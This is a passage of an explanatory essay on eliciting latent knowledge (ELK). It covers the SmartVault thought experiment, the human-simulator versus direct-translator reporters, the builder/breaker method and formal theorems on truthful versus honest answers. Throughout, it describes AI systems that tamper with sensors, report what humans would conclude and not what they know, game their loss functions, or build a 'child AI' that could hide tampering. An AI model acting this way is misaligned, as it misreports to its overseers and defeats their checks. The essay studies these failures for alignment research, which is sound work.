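# Counterexamples to training AI models to report honestly by asking them questions

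## The setting: a model that predicts and a reporter that answers questions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report honestly what it knows, including things the people asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC looks for ways to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. Its executive director writes in the post *Returning to ARC* that it now works mainly on explaining mechanistically how neural networks behave, but newer theoretical work still starts from the 2021 statement of the problem.

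A fact is latent knowledge when a model uses it to produce its output but the output does not show it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone that streams its camera images and LiDAR readings (distances measured by laser) to a human. The human receives the same data as the drone's AI but cannot interpret the LiDAR points, while the AI may have good estimates of the sizes and distances of surrounding objects.

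An obvious way to get at such knowledge is to train the model to answer questions and reward it for right answers. But this requires someone to know the right answers, and nobody knows them for the interesting questions. Christiano and colleagues argue that this kind of training can go wrong even if every answer used in training is correct. They support this with a series of counterexamples, which are possible cases, described in some detail, where a training method produces a model that gives a plainly wrong answer although it knows the right one. These are thought experiments about what could happen with some model. Experiments would be needed to find out how often it happens with the models people actually train.

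### The SmartVault

The running example is what Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault, a building with a diamond inside. It is full of sensors and actuators that can stop even very sophisticated burglars when operated in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so they train an AI to do it.

The core of that AI is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would show afterwards if the vault carried out those actions. Humans rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search then runs through a great many action sequences, gets a forecast and a rating for each, and executes the one with the best-looking future. (How clever the search is makes no difference to the argument; trying every sequence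 in turn would do.)

Some action sequences are simple enough for a human to follow. Others are long strings of actuator movements that nobody can interpret, so the owner has to judge them by the predicted footage alone. Footage that shows a diamond earns a good rating whether or not there is a diamond in the vault, so the best-rated sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and the ratings stay high. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search maximises a rating that depends on the footage.

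Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it. This approach may fail once the AI's plans are sophisticated enough, and the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending a person in to look has the same weakness, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself. People could also refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will probably build them anyway.

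A better solution is to use information inside the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could not have correctly forecast the footage after the camera stopped showing the real room without in some sense "knowing" about the tampering. A single correct forecast is weak evidence for this, because a predictor that accounted for neither the theft nor the tampering would also forecast a diamond on its pedestal, and would be right by luck. Accuracy over many sequences is stronger evidence, including sequences where the tampering fails or where the fake picture later tears and exposes the empty room. To get all of those right, a predictor must keep track of the camera's state somewhere in its computation.

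Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one of their informal criteria is similar. Under this criterion, some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model predicts better because of it. Friedl and colleagues represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and leave open whether the system has anything like a mind.

If the model contains the information, asking for it seems like the remedy. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is an ordinary question about a physical object, not about the AI's intentions. The owner would not need to understand how the tampering works, because a "no" is enough reason to reject the plan.

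### The reporter and the baseline method

The predictor outputs only video, so it cannot answer the question by itself. One can think of it as working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then rendering that as video. Christiano and colleagues attach a reporter to the first stage. The reporter takes the predictor's internal state and a question as input, and outputs an answer in human language.

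In an appendix they make this concrete with a variational autoencoder, a type of network that summarises a situation as a list of numbers, $z$, and generates the observations from that summary. Write $b$ for the footage before the actions, $a$ for the actions and $c$ for the footage afterwards. The network learns a forecast $p(z\mid b,a)$, a revised estimate $q(z\mid b,a,c)$ that also takes the later footage into account, and a decoder $p(c\mid z)$ that turns the summary into footage. In its standard form, the training loss for such a network is

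$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid b,a,c)\,\|\,p(z\mid b,a)\big)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(c\mid z)\big].$$

The KL term measures how much the network revised its forecast after observing what happened. The other term is large when the summary accounts poorly for the footage.

In each round of the reporter's training, a human looks at $b$, $a$ and $c$ and asks a question that seems to have a clear answer. The reporter receives the question and a $z$ drawn from the revised estimate, and it answers. The human then gives the answer a loss of zero if it is good and a positive loss if it is bad.

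In the baseline method, humans ask only about situations in which they are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault in ways that people can fully follow, sometimes trying to tamper with the sensors but so clumsily that everybody notices. The reporter trains on questions about these scenes, and the developers hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that nobody can follow. This is plausible because the predictor has already built up an understanding of the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into human terms. A reporter that does so is called a direct translator. The developers worry that training will instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a human would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

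A finite set of training questions does not alone determine how a reporter will answer other questions. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Data collected in 2021 cannot rule out this reporter, but nobody expects training to produce it, because training methods have an inductive bias, a tendency to pick one model among several that fit the data equally well. Developers who do not trust this bias can add a regulariser, which is a penalty in the training loss. Between two reporters that get every training question right, training then favours the one with the smaller penalty.

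### Bayes nets as a model of thought

To argue about which reporter will result from training, we have to assume something about what goes on inside the predictor. In their test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, and that the two nets differ.

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, where an arrow from one variable to another indicates that the second depends directly on the first. Each variable comes with a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

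$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\big(v_i\mid \text{parents of } v_i\big).$$

A small example of the human's net has four nodes: the action sequence $A$, camera tampering $T$, the diamond being in the room $D$, and the footage $F$. Arrows run from $A$ to $T$ and $D$, and from both of those to $F$. Using invented numbers, suppose the human can't understand the action sequence and puts the chance of tampering at 1% and the chance that the diamond survives at 90%. The footage shows a diamond if there is one in the room or if the camera has been tampered with, and otherwise shows an empty pedestal. The chance of seeing a diamond is then $0.9+0.1\times0.01=0.901$. If the human sees one, the probability that it is really there rises to $0.9/0.901$, or about 99.9%.

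The predictor's net might have five nodes: the action sequence $A$, the material at the pedestal's coordinates $X$, the light entering the lens $L$, the signal on the camera's output wire $S$, and the footage $F$. Arrows run from $A$ to $X$ and $S$, from $X$ to $L$, and from $L$ and $S$ to $F$. Suppose this action sequence has a 98% chance of putting a recorded loop of the diamond on the wire and a 3% chance of leaving the diamond where it was. The footage will show a diamond with probability $0.03+0.97\times0.98$, about 98%. Given that footage, the probability that there is a diamond on the pedestal is still only about 3%.

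Both nets predict a diamond on the screen, but their descriptions of the room are almost completely different. The predictor's net also has no node called "diamond" or "tampering", so someone has to supply the rule that carbon in a certain arrangement at certain coordinates counts as the diamond being in the room. The rule fits in one sentence for a net this small, but it could be enormously complicated if there is a severe ontology mismatch, where the predictor's basic concepts do not match human ones.

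Generating a random scenario from such a net is easy, since one starts at the top and draws each node in turn. Reasoning backwards from an observation to its causes can be very hard, because one has to compare all the explanations that might account for the observation. This took one division in the human's four-node net, but it can be infeasible in a big net, and both the predictor and a human simulator would then have to use approximations.

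Real neural networks are messier than this, as Christiano and colleagues admit. They argue that such a predictor is possible, so a method meant to work for any predictor has to work for this one. They also think it would be odd for a method to cope with a realistic tangle of heuristics but fail on something so orderly. That seems right, but failure on Bayes nets shows only that a method is unsafe in some cases. It is very little evidence of how likely the method is to fail on a network that somebody has trained.

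### The builder and the breaker

The counterexamples come from a kind of game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker responds with a test case that specifies how the predictor works and how the humans reason. The builder then describes the reporter that the method should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

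*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that any counterexample is fair, however unlikely, because the game is used for worst-case reasoning. But the breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original, the diamond has clearly been stolen. Replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, so the builder would not lose the game if the reporter gave a debatable answer about it.

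Christiano and colleagues look for a solution that works even in the worst case for two main reasons. They fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. This approach is also faster, because researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run a single experiment. However, a worst-case solution may not exist. Christiano put the chance that one does at perhaps 50%.

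### What a solution may cost

A solution must also be competitive, meaning that it requires only a little more computation than training the same model without the safety measure. This rules out many otherwise reasonable ideas. The requirement is there for the same reason as with the vault, because someone will be tempted to build a system without the safety measure if the honest one needs much more computation or is much worse at its job.

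Christiano and colleagues explain this by comparing the modified model with an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would have trained if they had cared only about performance. The modified model must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do its original job about as well when it isn't answering questions. When it does answer one, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

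In practice this mostly means leaving the predictor alone. ARC ran a prize contest for new methods in early 2022, and a commenter on the announcement guessed that training the reporter might cost about 10% as much as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's cost would then bring it to 20%, which is tolerable. Interfering with the predictor is riskier. If developers force it to use only human concepts from the start, so that nothing needs translating, it may lose whatever unfamiliar concepts made its forecasts good, and a rival who skipped the restriction would have the better model. Someone in the same discussion conceded that this approach could still work in practice if the loss of performance is small and developers agree among themselves not to build the other kind of model, but the builder in the game cannot assume either condition.

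## Why training on questions humans can answer may fail

The baseline method can produce at least two reporters that give the same answers throughout training and differ only afterwards. The two small Bayes nets for the vault are enough to show how each works. In that example, the predictor gave the action sequence a 98% chance of putting a recorded loop of the diamond on the camera's output wire, and the predicted footage showed a diamond on its pedestal.

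### Two ways to answer one question

The direct translator starts from the probabilities the predictor has computed for the nodes in its own net. Christiano and colleagues expect each node in the human's net to correspond to some function of the predictor's nodes. The translator applies these functions, fills in the human's net with the results, and answers from the nodes a human would have consulted. To answer whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the translator takes the predictor's node for the material at the pedestal's coordinates and applies the rule that carbon in a certain arrangement counts as the diamond. This gives a probability of about 3% that the diamond is there, so the translator answers "no".

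The function is a little longer for a question about where the diamond is. The human's node might have the values "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has one node for every point in space. The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then looks up which of the human's values covers that point.

The human simulator uses much less of the predictor. It takes everything a human observer would have seen (the earlier footage, the action sequence and the predicted later footage), but not the nodes for the pedestal, the lens or the wire. It then reasons as the human would, using the human's net. A human who sees the diamond on screen is 99.9% sure it is there, so the human simulator answers "yes".

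Christiano had already written both procedures as formulas earlier in 2021, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Suppose the human thinks in terms of possible histories of the world, $s$, with a probability distribution $P$ over them and a function $O$ that gives the observations each history would produce. The AI has its own histories $s'$, with $P'$ and $O'$. After observations $\omega$, the two answers to a question $q$ are

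$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c\big(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega)\big)\big)$$

Here "Answer" turns a distribution over the human's histories into a reply in words, and $c$ translates the AI's histories into the human's. The formula for the human answer contains no $c$. It still links the AI's picture to the human's, but by a detour through the observations:

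$$c^*(s')=P\big(s\mid O(s)=O'(s')\big).$$

In Christiano's example, one of the AI's histories has a cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The translation $c$ distinguishes the two, but the detour $c^*$ translates both as "there is a cat in the room", because a human would see the same thing either way. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same comparison between two vaults with identical footage, only one of which still contains the diamond. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both.

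To make the function $c$ concrete, Christiano and colleagues also built an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. The predictor there models every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these totals by objects with typical sizes and movements, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. Suppose someone asks how likely such an object is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which the object's exact pattern of cells appears at that place and time. The human simulator instead converts each cell history into totals, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and adds up the probabilities based on those inferred objects. In this example $c$ is a list of objects and their cell patterns, and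 the honest answer is unambiguous.

### A thousand scenes that both get right

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developers collect 1,000 training scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault, and people are sure what happened in every one. Then a stronger AI runs the vault for another 1,000 scenes. In every scene, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| Scenes | Number | Direct translator | Human simulator |
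|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond stays | 900 | yes | yes |
| Training: visible theft | 70 | no | no |
| Training: theft with clumsy camera tampering | 30 | no | no |
| Later: diamond stays | 940 | yes | yes |
| Later: visible theft | 40 | no | no |
| Later: theft behind perfect footage | 20 | no | yes |

Both reporters finish training with zero loss. In the later scenes, the direct translator is still right every time, while the human simulator is wrong about all 20 hidden thefts. The simulator's error rate across those scenes is 2%, which might be tolerable if the reporter only had to describe what happened.

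But the vault also uses the reporter to choose its plans. Suppose skilled burglars are on their way and the search considers 10,000 action sequences. Of these, 9,780 end with an obviously empty pedestal, 200 protect the diamond, and 20 lose it while a recorded loop hides the theft. The human simulator approves the last two groups, and the search picks the sequence with the best rating. A real defence leaves broken glass and a fight on the footage, so people give it 90 out of 100 at most, while the recorded loop shows a quiet room and gets 99. The search therefore chooses a hidden theft every time, whereas a random choice among the 220 approved sequences would lose the diamond one time in eleven. If the direct translator does the checking, it also rejects the 20 thefts, and the vault executes the best of the 200 real defences.

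In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano explains in general terms why optimising for apparent security predictably leads to hacked sensors. Corrupted sensors can show a level of security that nobody could achieve in reality. A comment under *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing ARC's work on ELK, adds that the difficulty of faking the picture stays constant while the real task gets harder. If so, the problem is worst when the owner most needs the vault.

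### The premises and the objections to them

The example is an instance of an argument with five premises, and one can object to each of them.

The labels are human judgements about footage and actions. In the baseline method these judgements are also true, but the same 1,000 answers fit the rules "say what is the case" and "say what a human would conclude" equally well. The second rule describes more literally where the answers came from, and if people make even a few systematic mistakes, it is the only one of the two that fits. Grading the answers in some other way doesn't obviously help. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, another post from 2021, Christiano points out that a model could learn to game any loss function. It would then answer badly wherever people can't tell a good answerer from a bad one.

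The argument also assumes that both reporters exist and fit the labels. One objection is that real models are not Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues insist that a Bayes net predictor is possible, and say they found similar counterexamples in all the other simple test cases they tried. An earlier version of their report included a predictor that makes deductions in propositional logic. They concede that messiness may delay the problem. To caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for a messy AI with up to a trillion, because most of the messy AI's parameters would not belong to any single model of the world. Other researchers draw the same distinction for language models without using Bayes nets. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a model's internal features track the truth while its outputs match what an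 evaluator can observe. A real network might learn a mixture of the two reporters, translating for some questions and simulating for others, but it would still answer some questions wrongly.

The next premise is that the training loss doesn't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. The baseline loss depends only on the answers, and both reporters give the same answers in training. The loss also fails to rule out a reporter that says "banana" in 2022, but that reporter is not a concern because it needs a special exception on top of an otherwise complete reporter, and even a mild preference for simplicity would eliminate it. The human simulator follows one rule throughout, so to penalise it, developers would have to find some other feature that it has and the direct translator lacks.

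Training may therefore settle on either reporter. This is probably the most disputed step, because honest translation may be the natural thing for a model to learn. After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected some strategy to make smart enough models generalise in this way. However, predicting what a human would say is also a natural thing to learn, especially for an AI that has to predict humans anyway. Judging by the formulas, the human simulator could even be simpler, since it needs only the two models of the world, while the direct translator also needs $c$, which might be very complicated. Christiano was not very confident in this comparison and called his argument "kind of shaky". Perhaps $c$ is simple, or perhaps a model that contains $c$ can derive most of the human's model of the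 world from it without added complexity. Only experiments can show which reporter a particular training run will find.

Finally, the two reporters differ only where people cannot check. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the human simulator reaches the right conclusion wherever an observer would. If a hidden theft comes to light later, for example when a jeweller examines the fake a year afterwards, the developers could label that scene correctly. Such labels would count against a reporter that simulates a person watching the footage, but they would fit one that simulates a person who has also heard from the jeweller. Thefts that nobody ever discovers would still have no correct labels.

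If the premises hold, a perfect score on the training questions is no evidence about which of the two reporters the developers have.

### Does a merely possible case matter?

Someone could accept all of this and still think that nobody should discard a method because of a case that may never occur. Most engineering works this way, since every design has some imaginable failure.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano answers that nobody knows what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive, so he wants methods that have survived a very wide range of possible failures. Requiring an algorithm to work even in simple or extreme toy cases also makes the research easier, because researchers can spend much of their time on those cases, which are simpler to reason about. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of "egregious misalignment" (an AI that strategically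 deceives people and resists correction) at 25–50%. If the search fails, he expects it to turn up some simple situations in which such misalignment seems inevitable, which would also be worth knowing.

For Christiano and colleagues, the game between builder and breaker plays a role similar to proof in theoretical fields. A win for the breaker means that the method has no guarantee. They would still use imperfect methods in an emergency. If they had a powerful AI and far too little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as problematic if even one of them reported tampering. So the objection is good against anyone who concludes from the counterexample that the baseline will fail in practice, but Christiano and colleagues do not conclude that.

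Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that a range of research programmes neglect what he calls the "sharp left turn", the point where a system becomes generally capable and its abilities carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. He raises two problems for ARC's programme, which on his view make the worst cases ARC considers too mild. The first is that an AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, just as human technology accumulated in culture and not in genes, so there might be no quick way to correct bad behaviour through training. The second is that the AI's concepts might suddenly become unintelligible to the reporter, right when its abilities start to extend far beyond the training data.

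Christiano replied that ARC had considered several ways abilities could arise outside ordinary training, such as a model searching internally for good policies or designing new algorithms with their own risks. He thought some of these were real problems, but none looked fatal to him. For unintelligible concepts, he pictured the reporter following the predictor through training in small steps. He asked for a description of a specific computation that stays accurate in new situations while the reporter's answers stop matching it. Without that, he could not tell whether Soares was claiming more than that ELK might be unsolvable.

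Another participant objected that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part, in which case people who work only on concrete problems would never get to it. Christiano answered that "concrete" did not have to mean "formal". He wanted examples of how the difficulty makes particular approaches fail, and he thought existing approaches failed for much more basic reasons.

The human simulator is one of those basic reasons. It defeats the baseline method without any sharp left turn, so the counterexample does not depend on who is right. The dispute matters more for how much solving ELK would achieve. Christiano and colleagues hope this would remove much of the difficulty of alignment, and Soares gives reasons to doubt that.

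### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues specify that the breaker wins only if the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer even though it knows that answer is false.

A model understands the question if, for instance, it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. An unambiguously wrong answer is usually about something concrete that a human can easily grasp and that is a central example of the concept, even if the events leading up to it are incomprehensible. As Ajeya Cotra explains in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, a robber might steal a diamond using technology that no human could follow, but people can still understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

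It is harder to define what it means for the AI to know a fact. Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a convincing case that it does, though they do not claim that knowledge always requires all of them. Some signs concern the question itself. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand, and the AI's answer is far from the better one. Other signs connect the fact to the AI's success. The best prediction depends on the fact, and some feature of the AI's computation tracks the fact and thereby improves the AI's predictions. This connection also holds in the case at hand, so the AI's output there scores clearly better than it would have if its answer to the question had been true.

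The recorded loop easily passes this test if the question is whether the camera shows the real room. Without the tampering, the same burglary would have put an empty pedestal on the screen, and the predictor's forecast would have been badly wrong. A reporter that denies the tampering therefore fails to report something the predictor knows.

In one of ARC's harder cases, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no notion of a solid object that lasts. If someone asks whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should normally say yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. But suppose somebody secretly swapped the chair at 7:05 for one chosen to look identical. It would then be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This would still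 be wrong if the culprit replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, even though people might then disagree about whether it is the same chair. The question of why the chair looks the same has a clear answer in both cases, so a reporter that conceals the replacement has failed, provided that the predictor kept track of it.

Miasma is a different case, in which the AI knows that viruses cause flu while the people questioning it believe in bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, since people use that word for whatever really causes such clusters of illness. If a bioterrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned all ten, they would want it to say that there was no miasma. But they would never accept either answer as grounds for a counterexample, because the human theory of miasma is too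 poor for any statement about it to be unambiguously wrong, so the breaker has to find a better case.

They make a similar distinction for explanations of human behaviour. Suppose Bob is asked for a random number and says "7", but tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice. The reporter may call the choice random, because people have no explanation of such choices that the machines could contradict. But if Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, people assume that he remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that stored this fact and now produces the answer, "he learned it in school" is a false explanation.

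In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner doubts that one can separate clear questions from unclear ones in this way. Whether something is "the same diamond" depends on how people think about diamonds as well as on the diamond, and a search that optimises hard may find exactly the situations where the details of human thinking matter. According to another comment there, ARC has no precise definition of "unambiguous" and doesn't need one yet, because there are plenty of cases in which the methods plainly fail. That seems enough to justify using the criteria to reject the baseline, but it doesn't remove Steiner's worry, because even if a reporter had no plain failures, a planner might still search for plans about which the right answer is debatable.

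### When the predictor loses track of the diamond

*Is ELK enough?* describes a case in which even the direct translator might give a wrong answer to a simple question. In this case, a plan permanently feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the vault had done nothing, which the post calls "going into the matrix". The position of the physical diamond then no longer affects any observation, so an efficient predictor can stop tracking it. The predictor still has to predict a diamond on the screen, and for this it can reuse the variable that used to represent the real one. The direct translator reads that variable and reports that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief has taken it.

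In this case the owner could ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor must have inferred that somebody has, because its shortcut is safe only if the sensors never go back to showing the real room. But the post describes another case in which this question might not help either. The plan now builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot predict what this "child AI" will do, but it can predict that the screen will keep showing a diamond, much as a chess player can expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen without predicting his moves. It might then never infer whether the child AI tampers with the sensors. The owner would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI capable of tampering with them, and further cases could require yet another question.

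A comment under the post objects that these predictors don't know where the diamond is. By ARC's criteria this seems right, at least for a predictor that has completely stopped tracking the diamond. After the switch, its forecasts no longer depend on the diamond's position, and nothing in its computation tracks that position. A wrong answer about the diamond then involves no hidden knowledge, so the breaker can't use it as a counterexample. An AI also can't act on the diamond's position if it has no information about it.

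However, the part of the system that chooses plans may be separate from the predictor and may have information about a plan that the predictor lacks. The commenter assumed that the planner and the reporter would share most of their computation, so the reporter could use the planner's information. The post's author agreed that the examples would not really apply to such a system, but pointed out that ELK as stated does not require developers to have access to the planner.

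A reporter that says "yes" here may not be translating correctly. The variable's meaning changed when the sensors were cut off, and the predictor had to represent that event in some form to make its forecast. A more careful translator would take this into account and reply that it no longer knows where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues never say exactly what the translation functions should do in general. They rely on examples where the intended answer is clear, and the matrix case is difficult partly because its intended answer is not.

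### How the argument developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an older version of the argument in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. He imagines two people trying to teach an AI what a strawberry is. User1 places objects on a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam, and User2 presses a button whenever the object seems to be a strawberry. But the button press is the last step in a causal chain that runs from the strawberry farm to the fruit on the pedestal, to User2's perception of it, and to User2's finger.

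Concepts that refer to a later part of this chain predict the button better because they account for everything that came before, including any errors. If User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, a model of what causes people to press the button can explain the label, but knowledge about fruit can't. An AI that has learned this concept would consider itself just as successful if it used a convincing plastic strawberry or a small robot that presses the button.

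Yudkowsky's version relies heavily on such mistakes in the labels. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano also starts with them. He calls honest answering the "intended policy" and gaming the loss function the "instrumental policy". He adds that reusing machinery it already has may be easier for an AI. For example, an AI that makes money on the stock market has to predict what people will do. It could apply the same model of people to those who write the training answers, whereas putting its own thoughts into words might require new machinery.

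Christiano proposed a training method to deal with both problems but did not think he had succeeded. After working on the proposal with him, a collaborator wrote *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which identifies many more problems and ways to patch some of them. By then, Christiano had argued in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that copying human answers might be simpler than translating honestly, even for an AI with no other reason to model people.

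At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues went further by assuming perfect labels and a reporter that builds its own model of humans. They consider this the harder problem because preventing the reporter from using the predictor's knowledge of people does not prevent it from learning about them on its own.

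## What can be proved about feedback on answers alone

The argument so far rests on thought experiments. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues stated a version of it with exact definitions and proved its conclusions as theorems. One theorem gives conditions under which rewarding true answers amounts to rewarding honest ones. The main result, however, is that even if all the feedback in training is correct, the developers may end up with an agent that tells them what they would conclude anyway. This result concerns the same ambiguity as the vault example.

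### Diagrams that include a decision

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets whose arrows represent causation and in which an agent chooses how to set some nodes. Suppose a weather presenter looks at a satellite picture and announces whether it is raining. The weather $Y$ and the picture $X$ are chance nodes, with an arrow from $Y$ to $X$. The announcement $D$ is a decision node, with an arrow from $X$ because the presenter sees the picture. A utility node $U$ depends on $Y$ and $D$ and gives one point if they match.

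The chance nodes come with probability tables. The agent supplies the table for the decision node by choosing what to announce for each picture, and this choice is its policy. Because the arrows are causal, the diagram also gives the effect of an intervention, which replaces one node's table and leaves the others unchanged. For example, moving the presenter to a wetter country changes the table for $Y$ but not how rain looks from space. Friedl and colleagues call each such version of the environment a distribution. They define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every distribution, and call it robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one is optimal.

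A training strategy consists of a utility function and an algorithm. The utility function may depend only on variables the developers can observe. The algorithm takes an initial agent and a dataset and returns a trained agent. The strategy solves ELK if the trained agent is robustly capable and answers honestly, including about variables the developers cannot observe.

### True answers and honest answers

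In this framework, a question asks for the value of some variable $Y$. The answer $D=y$ is truthful if $Y$ really has the value $y$. Whether it is honest depends on what the agent believes, so Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams: $\mathcal{M}^*$ for the environment as it is and $\mathcal{M}^A$ for the environment as the agent represents it. Write $p_A(v)$ for the probability that $\mathcal{M}^A$ gives to the value $v$ once the agent has made its observations. The answer $y$ is honest if

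$$p_A(y)=\max_{v}\,p_A(v).$$

In other words, an honest agent gives its best guess. (One could also take a question as asking for a probability or an average, and would then need a different definition.)

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he follows one of their wrong calls, his decision is honest but false. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he is convinced that somebody has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, though he had the right information and the error came from his bad model of the situation.

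Developers usually cannot inspect $\mathcal{M}^A$, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers when they can check them. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the number of points an agent expects is the probability it gives to its own answer, so it maximises its expected points by giving the answer it thinks most likely. For the same reason, a referee who gets a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirms should make the call he thinks is most likely to be right.

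Forecasters have long used a similar idea, called proper scoring rules. A common rule gives a forecaster a penalty of $(r-o)^2$, where $r$ is the stated probability of rain and $o$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is $p$, the expected penalty is $p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2$, which is smallest when the forecaster reports that belief, $r=p$.

Friedl and colleagues explain why this does not already solve ELK. Scoring rules need a full set of probabilities, whereas the agents in their paper assert a single value, as a chatbot does when it says the sun is shining. More importantly, a scoring rule assumes a forecaster who already cares about the penalty and will actually incur it. Similarly, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people bid what the object is worth to them because the winner actually receives it. In ELK, the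 developers are still shaping what the agent aims at, and they need it to stay honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded. They could not keep rewarding the answers they most want, because nobody would know which ones were right.

### When a capable agent's best guess is right

Theorem 4.1 is the positive result. If an agent is in a position to guess $Y$ correctly, its best guesses about $Y$ are always true above some level of capability. Above that level, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

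The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which showed that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment if it copes well with enough changes to that environment. The paper measures how well an agent copes by its regret $\delta$, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The changes are mixtures of local interventions, which alter a variable without reference to any other variable, for example by moving an object in an image. If the regret stays small under all of these, one can reconstruct the environment's causal diagram from the agent's policies alone, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$.

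An example with invented numbers shows how to infer a probability from a policy. Suppose the weather presenter has no picture to go on, and someone with a weather machine makes it rain with probability $m$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is $P$, the total chance is $m+(1-m)P$, and the best announcement changes from "dry" to "rain" when this passes one half. If the presenter switches at $m=0.375$, then $P=(0.5-0.375)/(1-0.375)=0.2$, which we can work out without asking the presenter for a probability. The algorithm in Richens and Everitt's proof likewise looks for mixtures at which the optimal decision changes, and works out both the arrows and the tables from them.

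Friedl and colleagues use this to prove that if every table in the agent's model is off by at most some multiple of $\delta$, then the probability it gives to each value of $Y$ after making its observations is also off by at most some multiple of $\delta$. They also prove that the agent is "in a position to guess correctly" only if those observations determine $Y$, so that the true diagram gives the true value a probability of 1. The agent then gives the true value a probability of at least $1-C\delta$ for some constant $C$, so the true value is its best guess once $C\delta$ is below one half.

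This result is quite narrow. It does not cover a predictor that gives the diamond a 3% chance of still being on its pedestal, because that predictor isn't certain either way. The constant $C$ grows with the number of variables upstream of $Y$ and the number of values they can take, so a bigger environment requires a more capable agent. As in Richens and Everitt, the best decision must also depend on how the environment is distributed, and the decision must not influence any part of the environment that the reward depends on. The second condition fits classification but rules out an agent whose reward depends on parts of the world that its actions change. Friedl and colleagues mention a later result that partly removes this restriction.

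The theorem holds for "almost all" diagrams, failing only for finely tuned probabilities. For instance, a variable that changes the spread of another variable but never its average might not affect the decisions of an agent that maximises average utility.

### Two goals with the same training record

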